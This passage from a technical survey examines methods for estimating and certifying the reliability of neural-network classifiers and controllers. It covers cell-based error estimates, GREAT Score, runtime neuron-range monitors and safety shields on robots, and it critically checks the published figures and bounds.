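Zhao and colleagues' main example has two inputs and 250 × 250 cells. The cells are slightly narrower than the smallest spacing found between points with different labels, so each cell should have a single true label. They estimate the weights by placing a smooth bump on each data point and adding the bumps together. To estimate a cell's error rate λᵢ, they run the classifier on random points in the cell and count the errors. If a cell contains data with two different labels, they set its error rate to 1.

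Most cells may contain no data, so their true label is unknown. The method labels these cells by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, which assumes that the classifier is right more often than not. If the classifier mislabels an entire empty cell, the estimate includes none of those errors.

This may explain why the estimate of λ is only 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper limit of 0.490%, when the classifier's error on test points is 1.8%. If the test points come from the operational profile, λ's estimate and the test error are estimates of the same probability and should be close. The upper limit also looks too low given the published variance of 0.000004, which gives a limit of 0.88% in the paper's own formula.

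Local certificates can replace the random tests. If a certificate with the correct label covers a share s of a cell, and inputs are spread evenly through the cell, then λᵢ is at most 1 − s. In two dimensions, a certified box 90% as wide as the cell covers 81% of it, so λᵢ is at most 19%. In 784 dimensions, a box of the same relative width covers only 10^−36 of the cell, so the bound is useless. A certificate in high dimension must span nearly the full width of its cell to give a useful bound.

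The number of cells also grows exponentially with dimension, so for images Zhao and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They compress MNIST digits to eight numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs to 16, divide this smaller space into cells, and test only the most probable ones. In each one, they test the classifier on small balls around full-size images.

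The estimated λ was 3.7% for MNIST, based on 170,000 cells, compared with a test error of 2.35%. For CIFAR-10, it was 23.4%, based on 23,000 cells, compared with a test error of 8.53%. The estimates are higher partly because they include errors on perturbed images. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 tests took about 43 hours of computing time. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover 99% of the probability and counting every input in the remaining cells as an error, which adds one percentage point to λ.

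A longer paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), replaces the most probable cells with a random sample of balls around reconstructed images, weighted by the operational profile. This also gives an estimate of the sampling error. But the balls all come from collected data, so the sample cannot include kinds of images that nobody has collected.

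The longer paper also explains how such an estimate could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In its example of an underwater vehicle, analysts start from a tolerable accident rate and trace possible causes back to individual components, which gives a maximum λ for the classifier. Local robustness results then count as evidence that λ is below this maximum. The paper notes that existing safety standards did not fit systems that learn from data and were still being revised. For aircraft, the ACAS Xu project with a fallback table does not need to estimate λ from a sample, because its argument for regulators relies on checking every box.

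Recent work accounts more explicitly for uncertainty about the operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the cell method to groups of language models that work together. It gives each cell's weight a range that narrows as records of actual use accumulate. In the two-cell example above, if the difficult cell's weight is known only to be between 5% and 15%, λ is between 1.95% and 3.85%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* takes a similar approach to an assessor's prior beliefs, and reports the least favourable conclusion that any defensible set of beliefs would give.

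### Drawing the inputs from a generative model

A generative model can supply any number of new test images. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use one to estimate a classifier's average robustness over a whole distribution. They generate an image with a known label c, run the classifier once, and compute

√(π/2) · max(0, f_c − the highest score of any other label),

where all scores lie between 0 and 1. The result is zero if the classifier is wrong, and at most about 1.25. The GREAT Score is the average over many generated images.

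The calculation needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on commercial services whose networks are secret. Li, Chen and Ho tested six services that classify faces by gender, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses. For 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the GREAT Score ranking correlated at 0.66 with a public ranking by accuracy under attack. Tuning the scale of the outputs to match known attacks raised the correlation to 0.90.

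Li, Chen and Ho also describe each image's score as a certified l2 radius and the average score as a guaranteed lower bound on the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example, but neither claim holds for classifiers in general. A classifier that always outputs 1 for its predicted label and 0 for the others gets the maximum score of 1.25 on every image it labels correctly, even if the decision boundary is only 0.001 away. The proof uses a theorem about functions averaged over random noise in their input, but here the noise goes into the generator, while the adversary changes the generated image.

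The tuning step raised one network's GREAT Score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing any of its labels, so the decision boundary did not move. The score is therefore not a certificate, though it is a quick way to compare networks.

The number of samples also limits the comparison. With the 500 images used, the paper's theorem gives an error of up to 0.80 at 95% confidence, while the untuned scores range only from 0.11 to 0.58. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives an error of about 0.08. This is small enough to distinguish the best networks from the worst, but not networks with similar scores.

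Running a verifier on each generated image and averaging the certified radii would avoid the faulty bound. The average would still describe the generator's images rather than real ones, and it could be high even if some images have a small radius or no certificate. If 90% of images have a radius of 1 and the rest have no certificate, counted as 0, the average is 0.9.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

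A system can also check during use whether each input lies in a certified tile, as Grese and Pasareanu suggest. The input distribution then determines only how often the check fails and the system needs a fallback.

For small balls around high-dimensional data, the check would almost always fail. A check based on certified balls around MNIST training images would flag every test image of a 1. Using Geng and colleagues' activation pattern for that digit instead would reduce this to 16%.

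Another option is to run the verifier on each new input, which the second theorem of Mangal and colleagues covers. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66%, this would flag at most about 34% of natural images, but some of the proofs take many minutes. Abstention built into training is much faster. For control systems, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that computes which states the system could reach next and verifies only that region. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computation.

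Cheng, Huang and colleagues use a much larger tile in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. The network they study, developed by Audi, reads camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. They record the range of each neuron in a late layer over the training images, then verify the rest of the network for all values within those ranges. During use, a monitor raises a warning if any of these neurons leaves its range.

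Such a monitor doesn't have to trigger warnings often. If a new image comes from the same source as n training images, the chance that it sets a new highest or lowest value for a given neuron is at most 2/(n + 1). With 10,000 training images and 100 monitored neurons, at most about 2% of new images would trigger a warning, regardless of the number of pixels.

Properties are harder to prove over such a large tile. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight. The proof also relies on a second, small network to recognise roads that bend right, so it doesn't cover right-bending roads that the second network misses.

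In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) verify the small network that chooses the robot's action instead of the large model that processes images and instructions. The large model passes a short list of numbers to the small network, which has two layers of 32 neurons and also receives readings from safety sensors, such as distances to obstacles. They use ε-ProVe to look for regions where the chosen action is safe whatever numbers the large model passes on. Outside those regions, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

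A partial cover guarantees that the share of time spent outside the certified regions is at most D times the uncertified fraction of the input space, where D is the highest density of the inputs in use relative to an even spread over that space. This bound is useful only in few dimensions. Suppose the inputs in use are spread evenly over half the range of every coordinate, so that D is 2^d in d dimensions. In two dimensions, D is 4, and an uncertified fraction of 0.25% guarantees that inputs fall outside the certified regions at most 1% of the time. In 784 dimensions, the same guarantee requires an uncertified fraction below 10^−238.

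The actual rate can be much lower than the bound. On a physical robot, 22.9% of the volume was uncertified, but the shield was active in only 7.8% of steps. A larger certified volume also does not guarantee fewer interventions. In simulation, an indoor robot with 78.9% of the volume certified needed its action replaced in 0.12% of steps, while another with 91.2% certified needed it replaced in 1.13% of steps.

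The physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8% without it. By the calculation used earlier for tests without failures, the true collision rate with the shield could still be about 15%. The certified regions for this robot were also less reliable than those in simulation, because ε-ProVe used only 100 samples per box. Corsi, Kim and Fox report 97.6% confidence that violations are at most 0.5%, but by ε-ProVe's formula, 100 samples give only 39% confidence for a single box.

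### When an input falls outside the tiles

The system then needs a safe fallback, such as a human operator, a simpler controller with its own proof, or, for ACAS Xu, the original lookup table. A photo-sorting program can decline to answer, but a moving car still has to be controlled.

The fallback also takes time. For the agents Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested, running the shield at every step made decisions 31 to 40 times slower. Running it only outside the verified regions reduced the slowdown to 13 to 22 times, because it was then active in 29% to 45% of steps. When the shield ran at every step, it corrected only 5% to 11% of actions, so many of the remaining checks were unnecessary. Merging about 60,000 small unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones made it faster to look up an input but also put some safe inputs in the unsafe regions.

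A safe action may not be useful either. In the simulations of Corsi, Kim and Fox, the shield eliminated all safety violations, but for the indoor robot with the larger certified volume it also reduced the task completion rate from 80.1% to 68.2%.
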